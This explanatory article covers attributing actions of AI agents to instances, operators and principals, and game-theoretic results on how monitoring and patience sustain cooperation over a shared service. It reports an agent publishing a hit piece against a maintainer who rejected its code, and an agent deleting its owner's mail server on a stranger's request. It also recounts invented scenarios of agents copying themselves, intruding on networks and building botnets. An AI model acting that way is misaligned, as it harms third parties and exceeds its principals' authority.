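# Attributing the actions of interacting AI agents, and what it does for cooperation

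## What does it mean to attribute an action to an AI agent?

Attributing an action to an AI agent means linking the action to the agent that performed it and, where needed, to the party the agent acted for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) breaks this down into which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation. An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans how to do a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and repeats. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write code. Where many agents act in one environment, a person who finds a deleted file or an overloaded server often cannot tell which agent caused it or whom that agent was acting for.

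Attribution helps people stop a faulty agent, undo the damage and perhaps decide who should pay for it. It also matters for cooperation. Agents that share a limited service do better as a group if each limits its use, but this restraint is hard to sustain when nobody can tell which agents are overusing it.

### Four questions about one blog post

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the account replied with a link to a post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite.

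Detection is noticing that a harmful or rule-breaking action took place, whoever did it. Shambaugh could do this easily because the post was public and named him. Detection is much harder when the harm is something like a slow server, which can have innocent causes.

Willison inferred that the account ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running autonomous agents, from its behaviour and the crustacean emoji in its profile. But an account name only shows whose login someone used. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called the post's author, "MJ Rathbun", an "alleged" AI agent, and pointed out that Moltbook, a social network meant for agents, had contained a lot of human activity posing as AI behaviour. When The Decoder wrote about the case, the agent was still running and nobody had claimed responsibility. The entry in the AI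 Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives both the deployer and the language model as unknown, but it also lists a later post by Shambaugh titled "The Operator Came Forward". So the link between the account and its operator seems to have come from the operator's decision to speak up, not from anything visible in the account.

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that is due to one agent's actions, judged by what would have happened otherwise. Even if investigators had found the agent and its complete log, they would still have to ask whether another model would have written the attack, or whether the same model would have written it under different standing instructions or with a person approving each post before publication. The database's list of allegedly implicated systems includes OpenClaw, the unknown model and SOUL.md, a file in which an OpenClaw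 user describes the character the agent should have. Formal measures of causal responsibility are meant to quantify these counterfactual comparisons.

Attributing an action can also mean deciding who is liable for the harm it caused. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities, so for now the liable party has to be a person or an organisation. There may be several, for example an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review what it does, and the corporation that hired the employee. Liability can remain unclear even when everything else seems settled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of someone who was not the owner. Everyone knew which agent had done it, but it was unclear whether responsibility lay with the agent, with the framework developers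 who had given it unrestricted access to the command line, or with the model provider whose training had left the agent vulnerable to this sort of pressure.

Researchers use "attribution" in different ways. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes causal responsibility in it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reserves "agent attribution" for the link from harmful behaviour to the responsible operator, and describes the ability to make that link as missing. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) requires two separate links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal. The two-link version is the most useful, because either link can fail while the other holds. There is also good reason to keep causal responsibility out of the definition. A reliable log can establish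 who sent a request but not, by itself, what would have happened without it.

### Model, instance, operator, principal

An investigator can attribute an action at four levels. The model is the trained network, such as one version of Claude or GPT, and thousands of agents may run on it at once. The agent instance is one running copy, with its own history, tools and task. Chan and colleagues compare it to a running process on a computer, as distinct from the program. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and runs the agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. When a travel company runs a booking agent for a customer, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. When the company uses the same agent to book travel for its own staff, it is both the operator and the principal.

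With a human employee, these levels mostly coincide in one body with one name and one employer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented story, set in 2030, to show how they separate for AI agents. A user lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while a cluster of small Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because it has been using its neighbours' networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. The logs contain an approval from "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The Qwen instances no longer exist, and no one claims the Claude agent that gave the approval.

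The name in the log is nearly worthless as evidence. At best it identifies a build of a model, and the eighteen instances in that house may have shared that build with any number of instances elsewhere. It does not identify an operator, and it would be silly to conclude that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. The name may also be false, since the agent supplied it. Arbel and colleagues add a version of the story in which one person strips the safeguards from a GPT-7 instance and tells it to assemble a network of hijacked machines. That instance starts fifteen Qwen agents, which lure an innocent Claude instance into a trap. In this version, a Claude instance performed the act, most of the causal responsibility lies with the GPT instance and its helpers, and the person who should answer for it does not appear in the log.

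Reid and colleagues list three more mundane reasons why knowing which agent acted may not reveal who is accountable for it. The agent may act through a service account that several principals share, or that belongs to none in particular. It may serve many users without any record of which user each task was for. Or the organisation's identity system may not link the agent to an accountable person. They think existing technology can close all three gaps within a single organisation. Tracing actions between organisations is harder, because each one logs only its own agents, and the records can't be connected unless the organisations have built a way to connect them. Delegation also makes the chain longer. An agent may hand a task to a second agent, which calls a third, and the instance that finally acts may have no record of who made the original request.

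Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to some human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another as actors with stable and coherent goals. They quote an opposing view from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Thin identity would be enough for that. They reply that principals often cannot foresee what an agent will do, and cannot watch every step without losing the benefit of delegation. Sanctions therefore have to reach the agent itself, much as the law punishes a shop assistant who commits murder and not only the shop. They also have to reach the right agent, because punishing the wrong AI does not deter the one that misbehaved.

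The last step is sound, but the argument needs agents whose goals stay stable long enough for a sanction to matter, and it is doubtful that current systems are like this. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrier and Wilder, 2026) tested frontier models in a simulated economy. It cautions that their dispositions in this area are not very stable, and that a change in the framing of the task or in the role suggested to the agent can change their behaviour dramatically. An instance that runs for twenty minutes also has little to lose. For now, the operator looks like the better target for sanctions, and identifying the instance is useful mainly for finding the operator.

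### Shared resources, monitoring and patience

A shared resource is one that many parties can use and that degrades when overused. Fisheries and pastures are the classic cases. For AI agents, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions communication networks, web services and roads. It also gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent makes a call whenever doing so helps its own task. The allowance runs out well before the daily reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

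An agent gains by overdrawing, which means taking more than the group's rule allows, because it keeps the whole benefit while everyone shares the harm. Overdrawing doesn't require malice, since an operator may only have told its agent to finish quickly. Overuse also spreads, since agents that see others taking more may take more themselves. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem, because operators who configure their agents to hold back lose out to those who do not. They also cite the classic finding that such commons can last under institutions that provide monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that grow with the offence.

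Whether restraint can last depends first on repeated interaction. If the same parties keep meeting, what one of them does in one round can change how the others treat it in later rounds. A party that overdraws in a single encounter keeps its gain, because the others have no later round in which to respond.

Monitoring here means the signals about past actions that reach those who can respond to them. Even a perfect log does not count if nobody who could respond reads it. The signals may show each agent's use exactly, roughly, or only as part of the group's total. Detection and attribution are conclusions that someone draws from these signals, and poor signals can support detection without supporting attribution.

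Patience is the weight a party gives to later rounds. The usual measure is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, earnings of 3 in the next round count for 2.7 now. At δ = 0.2, they count for 0.6, so a threat to take them away has little effect.

It is unclear whose patience counts when a party is an AI agent. Perrier and Wilder note that an agent may have no unique future continuation, since people can copy and branch it, and that repeated interaction may do less for cooperation if an agent attaches no importance to its continuations' reputation. The operator, however, may expect to use the same service for years. If the operator's patience is what counts, monitoring that traces actions only to the instance will not deter much.

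### Ten agents on one service

For example, ten agents, each with a different operator, might use a service of limited capacity over repeated rounds. The group has a rule about how much each agent may use, and an agent that loses access has to use a worse alternative.

| Situation in a round | Earnings |
|---|---|
| All ten agents restrain themselves | 3 for each agent |
| One agent overdraws, nine restrain themselves | 5 for the overdrawer |
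| All ten agents overdraw | 1 for each agent |
| An agent has no access to the service | 1 for that agent |

The group earns 30 a round if every agent shows restraint and 10 if every agent overdraws, so all ten operators have reason to want the rule. Each also has reason to break it, because an agent that overdraws alone earns 2 more than it would by complying. An excluded agent would lose 2 in every later round. Whether the threat of exclusion deters an agent depends on how much it values later rounds and how likely the others are to find out.

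Suppose ten agents, each run by a different operator, share a service, and a rule allows each agent 100 requests a minute. Each operator can see the total load on the service and its own agent's log, but not the other agents' logs. One day the total reaches 1,100 requests a minute, 100 more than the rule allows. One agent may have sent 200 requests while the others sent 100 each, or all ten may have sent 110. If one agent is responsible, nine operators will truthfully report that they found nothing unusual, and the tenth can falsely report the same. The operators have detected a breach of the rule but cannot attribute it to a particular agent.

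The company that provides the service may know more if it records the load for each account. But these records identify only accounts. Several agents may share one set of credentials, and Chan and colleagues observe that some services can trace an action to a pseudonymous user but not to a legal person. If the record identifies the agent that overdrew, the group can exclude only that agent, which is a targeted punishment. If the operators know only the total, their remaining threat is a collective punishment, in which they all stop restraining their agents. Every agent, including the compliant ones, then loses 2 a round.

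## How do monitoring and patience together sustain cooperation?

Suppose that the service's records always identify an overdrawer, and that the other nine operators then shut its agent out for good. An agent that keeps to the rule earns 3 in every round. With discount factor δ, this stream is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that overdraws earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when

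3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. An agent that overdraws gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. The later rounds together weigh δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss are equal when δ = 1/2.

An operator can have a low discount factor δ without being short-sighted, because δ also reflects the probability that the interaction will continue (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013, *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*). An operator that cares equally about all rounds but expects a 10% chance each round that the service will close should behave as if δ were 0.9.

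### Missed overdrawing and false accusations

Let q be the probability that the group catches an agent in a round in which it overdraws. The agent gains 2 for certain and loses its access only with probability q, so restraint is at least as good as overdrawing when 2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ). This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the group catches half of all overdrawing, δ must be at least 0.67, and if it catches a tenth, at least 0.91. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to overdraw every round until it is caught, because it faces the same choice in each round in which it still has access.

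On this formula even very poor detection is enough for a sufficiently patient agent. That stops being true once the group makes mistakes in the other direction. Let f be the probability that it wrongly excludes an agent in a round in which the agent kept to the rule. Access is now worth less, because an honest agent will eventually lose it anyway. Call the value of access L. An agent with access earns 2 more this round than one without, and with probability 1 − f it still has access next round, so

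L = 2 + δ(1 − f)L, which gives L = 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Overdrawing raises the chance of exclusion from f to q, which adds an expected loss of δ(q − f)L. This loss is at least 2, the gain from overdrawing, when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). The table lists the lowest δ at which restraint is at least as good as overdrawing.

| Chance of wrongly excluding an honest agent in a round | Group always catches overdrawing | Group catches half | Group catches a tenth |
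|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.71 | none |

The last entry is "none" because the formula would require δ = 1, and δ is always below 1. Under this rule, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation when q ≤ 2f. False accusations weaken the deterrent by reducing the extra risk that comes with overdrawing and by shortening the access that an overdrawer stands to lose. With f = 0.05, even an agent that hardly discounts the future can expect only about 20 rounds of access, worth 40. If q = 0.1, overdrawing adds 0.05 to the chance of losing this access, for an expected loss of 2. Any discounting makes that loss smaller than the gain from overdrawing.

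The cutoff depends on the payoffs. If an agent gained 1 instead of 2 by overdrawing, the group would need only q > 1.5f. But q must always exceed f by some margin, and a monitor that flags agents more readily usually raises both.

### Milder punishments, fines and long reviews

Permanent exclusion after a single flag is a wasteful rule. In *Lectures 5—6*, slides for an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) analyzes the equivalent problem for two partners who each choose between effort and shirking and see only a noisy good or bad result. If they stop cooperating for good after the first bad result, their average payoff falls toward the payoff from mutual shirking as δ approaches 1. A false alarm eventually ends the partnership, and patient partners care mostly about the time after that. In the ten-agent case with q = 0.1 and f = 0.02, an honest agent averages 2.45 a round at δ = 0.95, but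 only 1.67 at δ = 0.99.

Wolitzky's remedy is to end cooperation after a bad signal only with some probability, or only for a while, and to keep the punishment just severe enough to deter. For the ten agents, the loss from punishment times the extra chance of being punished, q − f, must equal the gain of 2, so the loss must be 2/(q − f). An honest agent is punished with probability f, so its average payoff is 3 − 2f/(q − f), which is 2.5 in this example. Once δ is high enough for the rule to work, raising it further does not change this average, because more patient agents lose more from each exclusion but the group can exclude them less often.

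Some of the loss comes from poor signals, and patience can't remove it as long as punishment only destroys value. Wolitzky shows that partners can avoid the loss if each has a separate signal and a partner with a bad signal pays the other. In a version for the ten agents, a flagged agent pays a fine of 2/(q − f), split among the other nine, and the group excludes it only if it refuses to pay. An honest agent sometimes pays after a false flag, but on average it receives as much from the false flags of others, so it still averages 3 a round. Paying is better than exclusion when 2/(q − f) ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − f). With q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, fines work when δ is at least about 0.95, whereas permanent exclusion failed at every δ. The practical difficulty is that the fine would be 40, more than thirteen rounds of honest earnings, and the operator has to have the money.

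The group can also wait for more evidence. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied an employer who sees whether an employee's work succeeds but not how hard the employee tried. Under a review strategy, the employer pays a fixed reward throughout a review phase and counts the successes at the end. If the count is satisfactory, a new review begins. If it isn't, both sides act as they would in a one-off encounter for a penalty phase, then start a new review. Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to an efficient outcome this way.

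Although a single flag is nearly useless for telling an honest agent from one that overdraws every round, the ten operators can tell them apart almost perfectly by counting flags over 1,000 rounds. With q = 0.1 and f = 0.05 as before, an honest agent collects about 50 flags, give or take 7, while a constant overdrawer collects about 100, give or take 9. If the operators punish any agent with more than 75 flags, they will wrongly punish an honest agent in fewer than one review in a thousand and miss a constant overdrawer in fewer than one in a hundred.

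Reviews also have weaknesses. An agent can overdraw in a few rounds without standing out from the false flags, and Radner notes that one with a very good record can slack off until the end of the phase. Delay, which Radner also stresses, is a bigger problem because reliable evidence takes time to accumulate and a distant punishment deters less. At δ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 rounds away counts for 0.00004 of its size, compared with 0.37 at δ = 0.999. Thousand-round reviews therefore suit only extremely patient operators, or agents that complete a thousand rounds in an afternoon.

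### The folk theorem, and why signals must separate the players

Exclusion, fines and reviews are particular rules, while the folk theorems of game theory describe what any rule could achieve among patient players. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved the best-known version for noisy monitoring in 1994. It covers imperfect public monitoring, in which all players see the same unreliable signal of what each of them did. For any combination of average payoffs that lies strictly inside the feasible range and gives each player more than the others could hold it down to, some equilibrium yields that combination if δ is close enough to 1. Players in this equilibrium respond only to the public signals, and none of them can gain by deviating after any history.

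The theorem needs an identifiability condition. For any two players, a deviation by one must change the probabilities of the signals differently from a deviation by the other, so that the signals make it possible to tell over time which agent overdrew. According to van der Schaar and colleagues, the 1994 assumptions imply that the number of signals is at least one less than the number of actions available to any two players combined. Two agents that can each either restrain themselves or overdraw have four actions between them, so they need at least three signals, and an indicator that shows only "normal load" or "high load" provides two.

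Fines illustrate the reason for the condition. Suppose the operators know only that the total load was high, and respond by making agent 1 pay agent 2. Agent 1 now has more reason to hold back, but agent 2 profits from every high reading and so has more reason to overdraw. If agent 2 pays agent 1 instead, agent 1 has more reason to overdraw. That leaves only collective punishment, which the group will sometimes inflict when no one has overdrawn, because the total is sometimes high by accident. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma with two signals, where evidence of defection leads to a loss of surplus because the players cannot transfer that surplus from the probable offender to the other player.

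Cooperation can lose much of its value when partners can detect shirking but cannot attribute it. In Wolitzky's partnership, each partner earns 2 when both make an effort, 3 by shirking alone, and 0 when both shirk. In an example where joint effort produces a good result 90% of the time and one shirker reduces this to 80%, each partner can average at most 1 if their strategies treat them alike. That is half of what full effort would earn, and greater patience (δ closer to 1) does not raise the limit. A separate signal for each partner would let patient partners average nearly 2.

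### How much monitoring can replace how much patience?

The 1994 theorem fixes the quality of monitoring and lets δ rise as far as necessary. Someone who runs a shared service faces a different question: whether its present logs are good enough for the operators it has. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both quantities vary and proved that in any equilibrium

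deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is how much more a player would earn in a round by deviating, averaged over the course of play. It is 2 for an agent among nine restrained ones. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of all later rounds relative to this one. Payoff variance measures how much the player's earnings vary from round to round. The formula includes it because rewards and punishments have to consist of better and worse rounds that actually occur.

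Detectability measures how strongly a deviation changes the distribution of signals. Each signal contributes the squared difference between its probabilities under compliance and under the deviation, divided by its probability under compliance. Detectability is the sum of these contributions, which statisticians call the χ²-divergence. A signal that is rare under compliance but common under the deviation contributes a lot, because it seldom triggers a punishment when agents comply.

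Suppose a bad signal about an agent appears in 10% of rounds when it restrains itself and in 50% when it overdraws. The bad signal contributes 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and the good signal 0.4²/0.9 = 0.18, so detectability is about 1.78. At δ = 0.9 the weight of the future is 9, and the right-hand side is √(9 × 1.78 × V) = 4√V, where V is the payoff variance. Deterring a gain of 2 therefore requires a standard deviation of at least 0.5 in the agent's earnings, which occasional exclusion can easily produce.

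If overdrawing raises the bad signal's rate only from 10% to 14%, the difference between the rates is a tenth as large and detectability is a hundredth as large, about 0.018. The bound drops to 0.4√V, so steady restraint would require earnings to have a standard deviation of 5. If an agent's earnings always lie between 1 and 5, as in the example, their standard deviation can't exceed 2, so at δ = 0.9 no rule that keeps earnings in this range can sustain steady restraint. With the weaker signal, δ would have to rise to about 0.999 to restore the bound to 4√V.

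The proof tracks the variance of a player's future earnings. To deter a deviation, future earnings must be lower after the signals that the deviation makes more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the resulting expected loss is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of future earnings. When signals are weak, the player's expected future earnings must therefore vary widely in every round in which it is tempted to deviate. This variation must show up in actual earnings fairly soon, because discounting shrinks later earnings. The bound comes from adding up the required variance over all rounds and comparing the total with the variance of actual earnings.

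Earlier results bounded incentives at each point in the game separately, so their bound grows with 1/(1 − δ). An equilibrium can make incentives very strong at one moment by letting the future depend mostly on what happens then, but this weakens incentives at other moments. Sugaya and Wolitzky averaged incentives over the whole game and replaced 1/(1 − δ) with its square root, which makes the bound much tighter when players are patient.

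The result also holds when players see different signals privately, and even when a neutral mediator collects every signal and tells each player what to do. Ten operators who hand all their logs to a trusted auditor face the same limit, because the auditor has no more information than the logs contain. Faster interaction doesn't remove the limit if evidence accumulates at a fixed rate per hour. The limit depends on detectability relative to 1 − δ, and shorter rounds reduce both, since they bring δ closer to 1 but supply less evidence per round.

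The bound is a necessary condition, so satisfying it does not guarantee cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a near-converse. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, players can reach almost any combination of payoffs that improves on the equilibrium of a single round. This requires that everyone sees the signals, that each player's action produces its own independent signal, and that no signal is extremely rare relative to 1 − δ. A more general version does not need separate signals, but one player's deviations must still be distinguishable from another's. The bound has no such requirement, so a group with a precise reading of total load can easily satisfy it and still be unable to cooperate well.

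Even with separate signals, the necessary and sufficient conditions are far apart. In a prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, where full cooperation pays 1, an average payoff of 0.9 is impossible if detectability divided by 1 − δ is below 2. The paper's sufficient condition for both players to reach 0.9 is a ratio of about 340. The formula is therefore good for identifying cases where high levels of cooperation are impossible, but much less useful for specifying a monitoring system.

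Long reviews add less than Radner's result might suggest. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares schemes in which a principal or mediator collects signals privately and can act on them later with schemes in which everyone sees the signals and responds as play goes on. When the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same order in 1 − δ under both. In the case of q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, permanent exclusion was a bad use of the evidence, and replacing it with either reviews or fines made cooperation sustainable.

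### Taking turns with two signals

Cooperation needs much less monitoring when competition for a shared resource is so destructive that any simultaneous use leaves the group worse off than letting one user have the resource alone. The efficient arrangement is then to take turns. Van der Schaar and colleagues study this case assuming only two public signals, good and bad, and they calculate an explicit minimum for the discount factor δ instead of requiring it to be close to 1.

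When all ten agents may use a service moderately, a bad signal such as high load or delay counts equally against all of them. Under turn-taking, only one agent may use the service at a time, so a bad signal is evidence that one of the waiting agents used it out of turn. The group can respond by giving the waiting agents less future access, and the active agent more, than they would have had after a good signal. This transfers access without wasting any, and nobody has to work out which waiting agent was responsible. The active agent might want to cause a bad signal itself to gain this extra access, so the theorem requires that doing so would reduce its current earnings enough to deter it.

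The scheme comes with an algorithm that each user can run on its own. In every round, it calculates an index for each user from the future payoff that user is currently promised, and gives the turn to the user with the highest index. After a good signal, it raises the promises to those who waited and lowers the promise to the active user. After a bad signal, it changes the promises in the same directions but by less, or leaves them unchanged, so those who waited lose part of their reward for waiting. Since all users see the same signals, they all calculate the same schedule.

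For two users, the minimum δ has a simple formula. If a lone user earns 10 a round, two simultaneous users earn 1 each, and the good signal appears with probability 0.8 when one is active and 0.3 when both are, then δ must be at least about 0.61. Above that level, more patience does not enlarge the set of efficient outcomes. The paper also simulates a server shared by three users, where the signal is whether measured delay exceeded a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold changes both how patient the users must be and how many ways of dividing access they can sustain.

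These results do not carry over to the ten agents, which earn the most when all of them use the service moderately at the same time. The results better fit a resource like a radio channel or a file lock, and even there attribution helps. In another of their examples, users compete for a prize, and the organiser can announce either that someone won or who won. Announcing who won exposes with certainty any user who wins out of turn. It always enlarges the set of efficient outcomes that two users can sustain, and when users interfere with each other to certain degrees, it is the only way to sustain any. However, it also takes away the winner's privacy.

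### Many equilibria

All of these results concern which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and a repeated game usually has many. Radner notes that repeating the inefficient one-round behaviour forever is an equilibrium at every discount factor, and that with enough patience there are infinitely many others. If no agent can gain by holding back while the other nine overdraw, then all ten overdrawing in every round is an equilibrium, even with perfect logs and δ = 0.99. An agent has reason to fear exclusion only if it expects the others to enforce it. Wolitzky remarks that analyses sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. The theorems don't imply that ten newly deployed agents would do so, and laboratory tests are needed to find out whether people do.

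Cavounidis and colleagues also point out that many equilibria work only if everyone knows the exact discount factor, δ. They ask which equilibria remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. With perfect monitoring, most of the usual outcomes survive. But if the players of a prisoner's dilemma each receive private signals that are independent of one another, given what the players did, the only equilibrium that survives is permanent defection. Exclusion and fines based on public records avoid this problem because they need only a δ above some threshold. An operator who doesn't know how patient the others are can still rely on these penalties, provided that everyone sees the same record.

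## What happens when only the group's total use is visible?

If agents never made mistakes, ten operators who saw only the total load on their service could cooperate as well as ten who saw every log. Suppose they agree that if the total ever exceeds the limit, they will all permanently stop restraining their agents from the next round on. An agent that overdraws then loses as much as if the group had identified it and shut it out, so restraint again pays when δ is at least 1/2. This also works for a hundred agents, because a single overdraw always pushes the total over the limit. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one public bit per round, showing whether anyone defected, is enough for a group of any size to cooperate.

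The threat does no harm here because the operators never have to carry it out. Once agents make mistakes, the operators must penalize every agent for one agent's error.

### Why the whole group has to pay

The total looks the same whichever agent overdrew, so a penalty that depends only on the total has to deter all ten agents. A single overdraw gains the offender 2, so every agent must expect to lose at least 2 when one occurs, which adds up to at least 20 for the group. Drawing lots to pick one agent for punishment doesn't help, because the offender would then face only a tenth of the risk and the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

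Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same difficulty in teams of people. In his model, each member chooses how hard to work, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and pay can depend only on the team's output. He proved that if the team always divides its whole output among its members, no way of dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

Border (2004) spells out the proof in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*. At the efficient level, a member's last bit of effort costs that member about as much as it adds to output. Suppose one of ten members slacks off enough to reduce output by $1. The slacker saves about $1 worth of effort, so a deterrent must cut the slacker's pay by at least $1. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much, or at least $10 in total. But output fell by only $1, and a team that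 pays out everything it earns can't cut total pay by more than that.

The team can avoid the problem by promising each member a fixed bonus when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when output falls short. Someone outside the team then has to keep the forfeited bonuses, and Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have an owner who is partly separate from the workers. The ten operators would need a similar outsider, because if they all paid a fine of 2 after a high total and then shared out the 20 equally, each would get its own money back. The company that provides the service could keep the fines, but it would then profit from every high reading, and the operators would have to trust its meter.

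There is an exception when members dislike risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when output is low. The spared member can receive what the others lose, so the money can stay in the team. If nobody knows in advance who will be spared, low output exposes each member to a gamble with a large possible loss, and a sufficiently cautious member will work to avoid that gamble. Operators would probably not accept such a contract, since a single mistake could ruin nine of them.

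Collective punishment also has to be believable. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who sees only whether a project succeeded and won't blame anyone who wasn't actually responsible for its failure. If the whole team is formally responsible, she can't tell who should have taken the lead, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Making one member responsible in advance solves the problem in their model, but only if the manager cannot sanction the others and the named member can get them to contribute. Similarly, a provider that hesitates to cut off nine innocent customers could make one operator answerable for the total, but this would help only if that operator could limit the other nine agents' use.

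### Shutdowns without cheating

Suppose now that each agent overdraws by mistake in 2% of rounds, perhaps because it repeats a request that only appeared to fail. The mistakes are independent, and any overdraw shuts the service for everyone. With ten agents, at least one makes a mistake in 18% of rounds (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so the service shuts that often even though no agent has cheated. With 100 agents, it shuts in 87% of rounds.

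An agent that deliberately overdraws makes the shutdown certain. This raises the risk by 82 percentage points in the group of ten, but by only 13 in the group of 100. Most of the deterrent is gone in the larger group because the shutdown would probably have happened anyway.

Cheating gains an agent 2 and raises the probability of a shutdown by only 0.82, so each of the ten agents must lose about 2.4 in a shutdown to offset the gain. Honest agents suffer this loss in 18% of rounds, which lowers their average earnings from 3 to 2.55. (These figures ignore the small direct effect of the mistakes on earnings.) In a group of 100 with the same payoffs, each agent would have to lose about 15 in a shutdown, and honest agents would suffer that loss in 87% of rounds. Their expected loss would be 13 a round, while access is worth only 2 a round more than the alternative. Under this rule, cooperation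 fails at every discount factor once the group has 35 or more agents.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) found the same pattern in a model of cartels. Firms in a cartel restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so it can't tell whether the price fell because a rival produced extra or because demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that if the price drops below a set level, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then restrict output again. A firm that produces extra earns more now but makes a period of competition more likely, and the agreement holds when that added risk offsets the gain.

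No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm can work out that weak demand is the cause, but they all join the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable again if they didn't respond to low prices. They have no milder option, since in the model they can't single out a suspected cheat for punishment.

Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry whose firms see prices weekly. During cooperation, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. Cooperation therefore lasts 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars that no one provoked. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter call this presumptive evidence that the railways used such a scheme,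 which seems about right. Economists had usually read a sudden collapse and recovery of prices as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, and it is hard to tell from prices alone which account is correct. A shutdown of the shared service would be similarly ambiguous, since either cheating or an ordinary run of mistakes could cause it.

The firms in the model do better if they give up some profit in normal times, because each firm then has less to gain by overproducing and the price wars can be rarer or shorter. Similarly, the ten operators could set the quota somewhat above the ideal one, so that an agent would gain less by exceeding it.

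### How much information a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky's single public bit fails for the same reason as the shutdown rule. If every player sometimes defects by mistake, the chance that one player's choice changes the bit shrinks toward zero as the group grows. For a fixed δ, waiting for several rounds of bits doesn't help, because the chance that one player changes the result over any fixed number of rounds still goes to zero, and signals from the distant future carry too little weight.

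Channel capacity, C, measures the information available to a group. It is the most that one round's public signal can reduce uncertainty about what each individual did, on average, whatever mix of actions the players choose. An indicator that shows only "normal load" or "high load" has a capacity of at most one bit. A reliable record of whether each of 100 agents overdrew can have a capacity of 100 bits.

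Sugaya and Wolitzky's first result is that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large, where N is the number of players. In any equilibrium, the average player's gain from deviating in a round is at most

constant × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where the constant depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. The formula resembles their 2023 bound, with information per player in place of detectability. If C/N is very small, the group can deter only deviations that gain very little, so the average player does roughly what pays best in the current round.

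The proof assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, so information that a signal reveals about agent 1 can't also be information about agent 2. The amounts it reveals about the N agents therefore add up to at most C, which is an average of at most C/N per agent. When the signal reveals little about an agent's behaviour, that agent has little to fear from it.

This is a problem for a group that relies on the total, because the total carries less information per agent as the group grows. Even if it shows exactly how many of the N agents overdrew, it has only N + 1 possible values and so carries at most log₂(N + 1) bits. That is at most 0.35 bits per agent for ten agents, 0.07 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000. Separate records avoid this problem because each additional agent adds its own record. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the ratings on eBay and Airbnb as an example of information that grows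 with the group.

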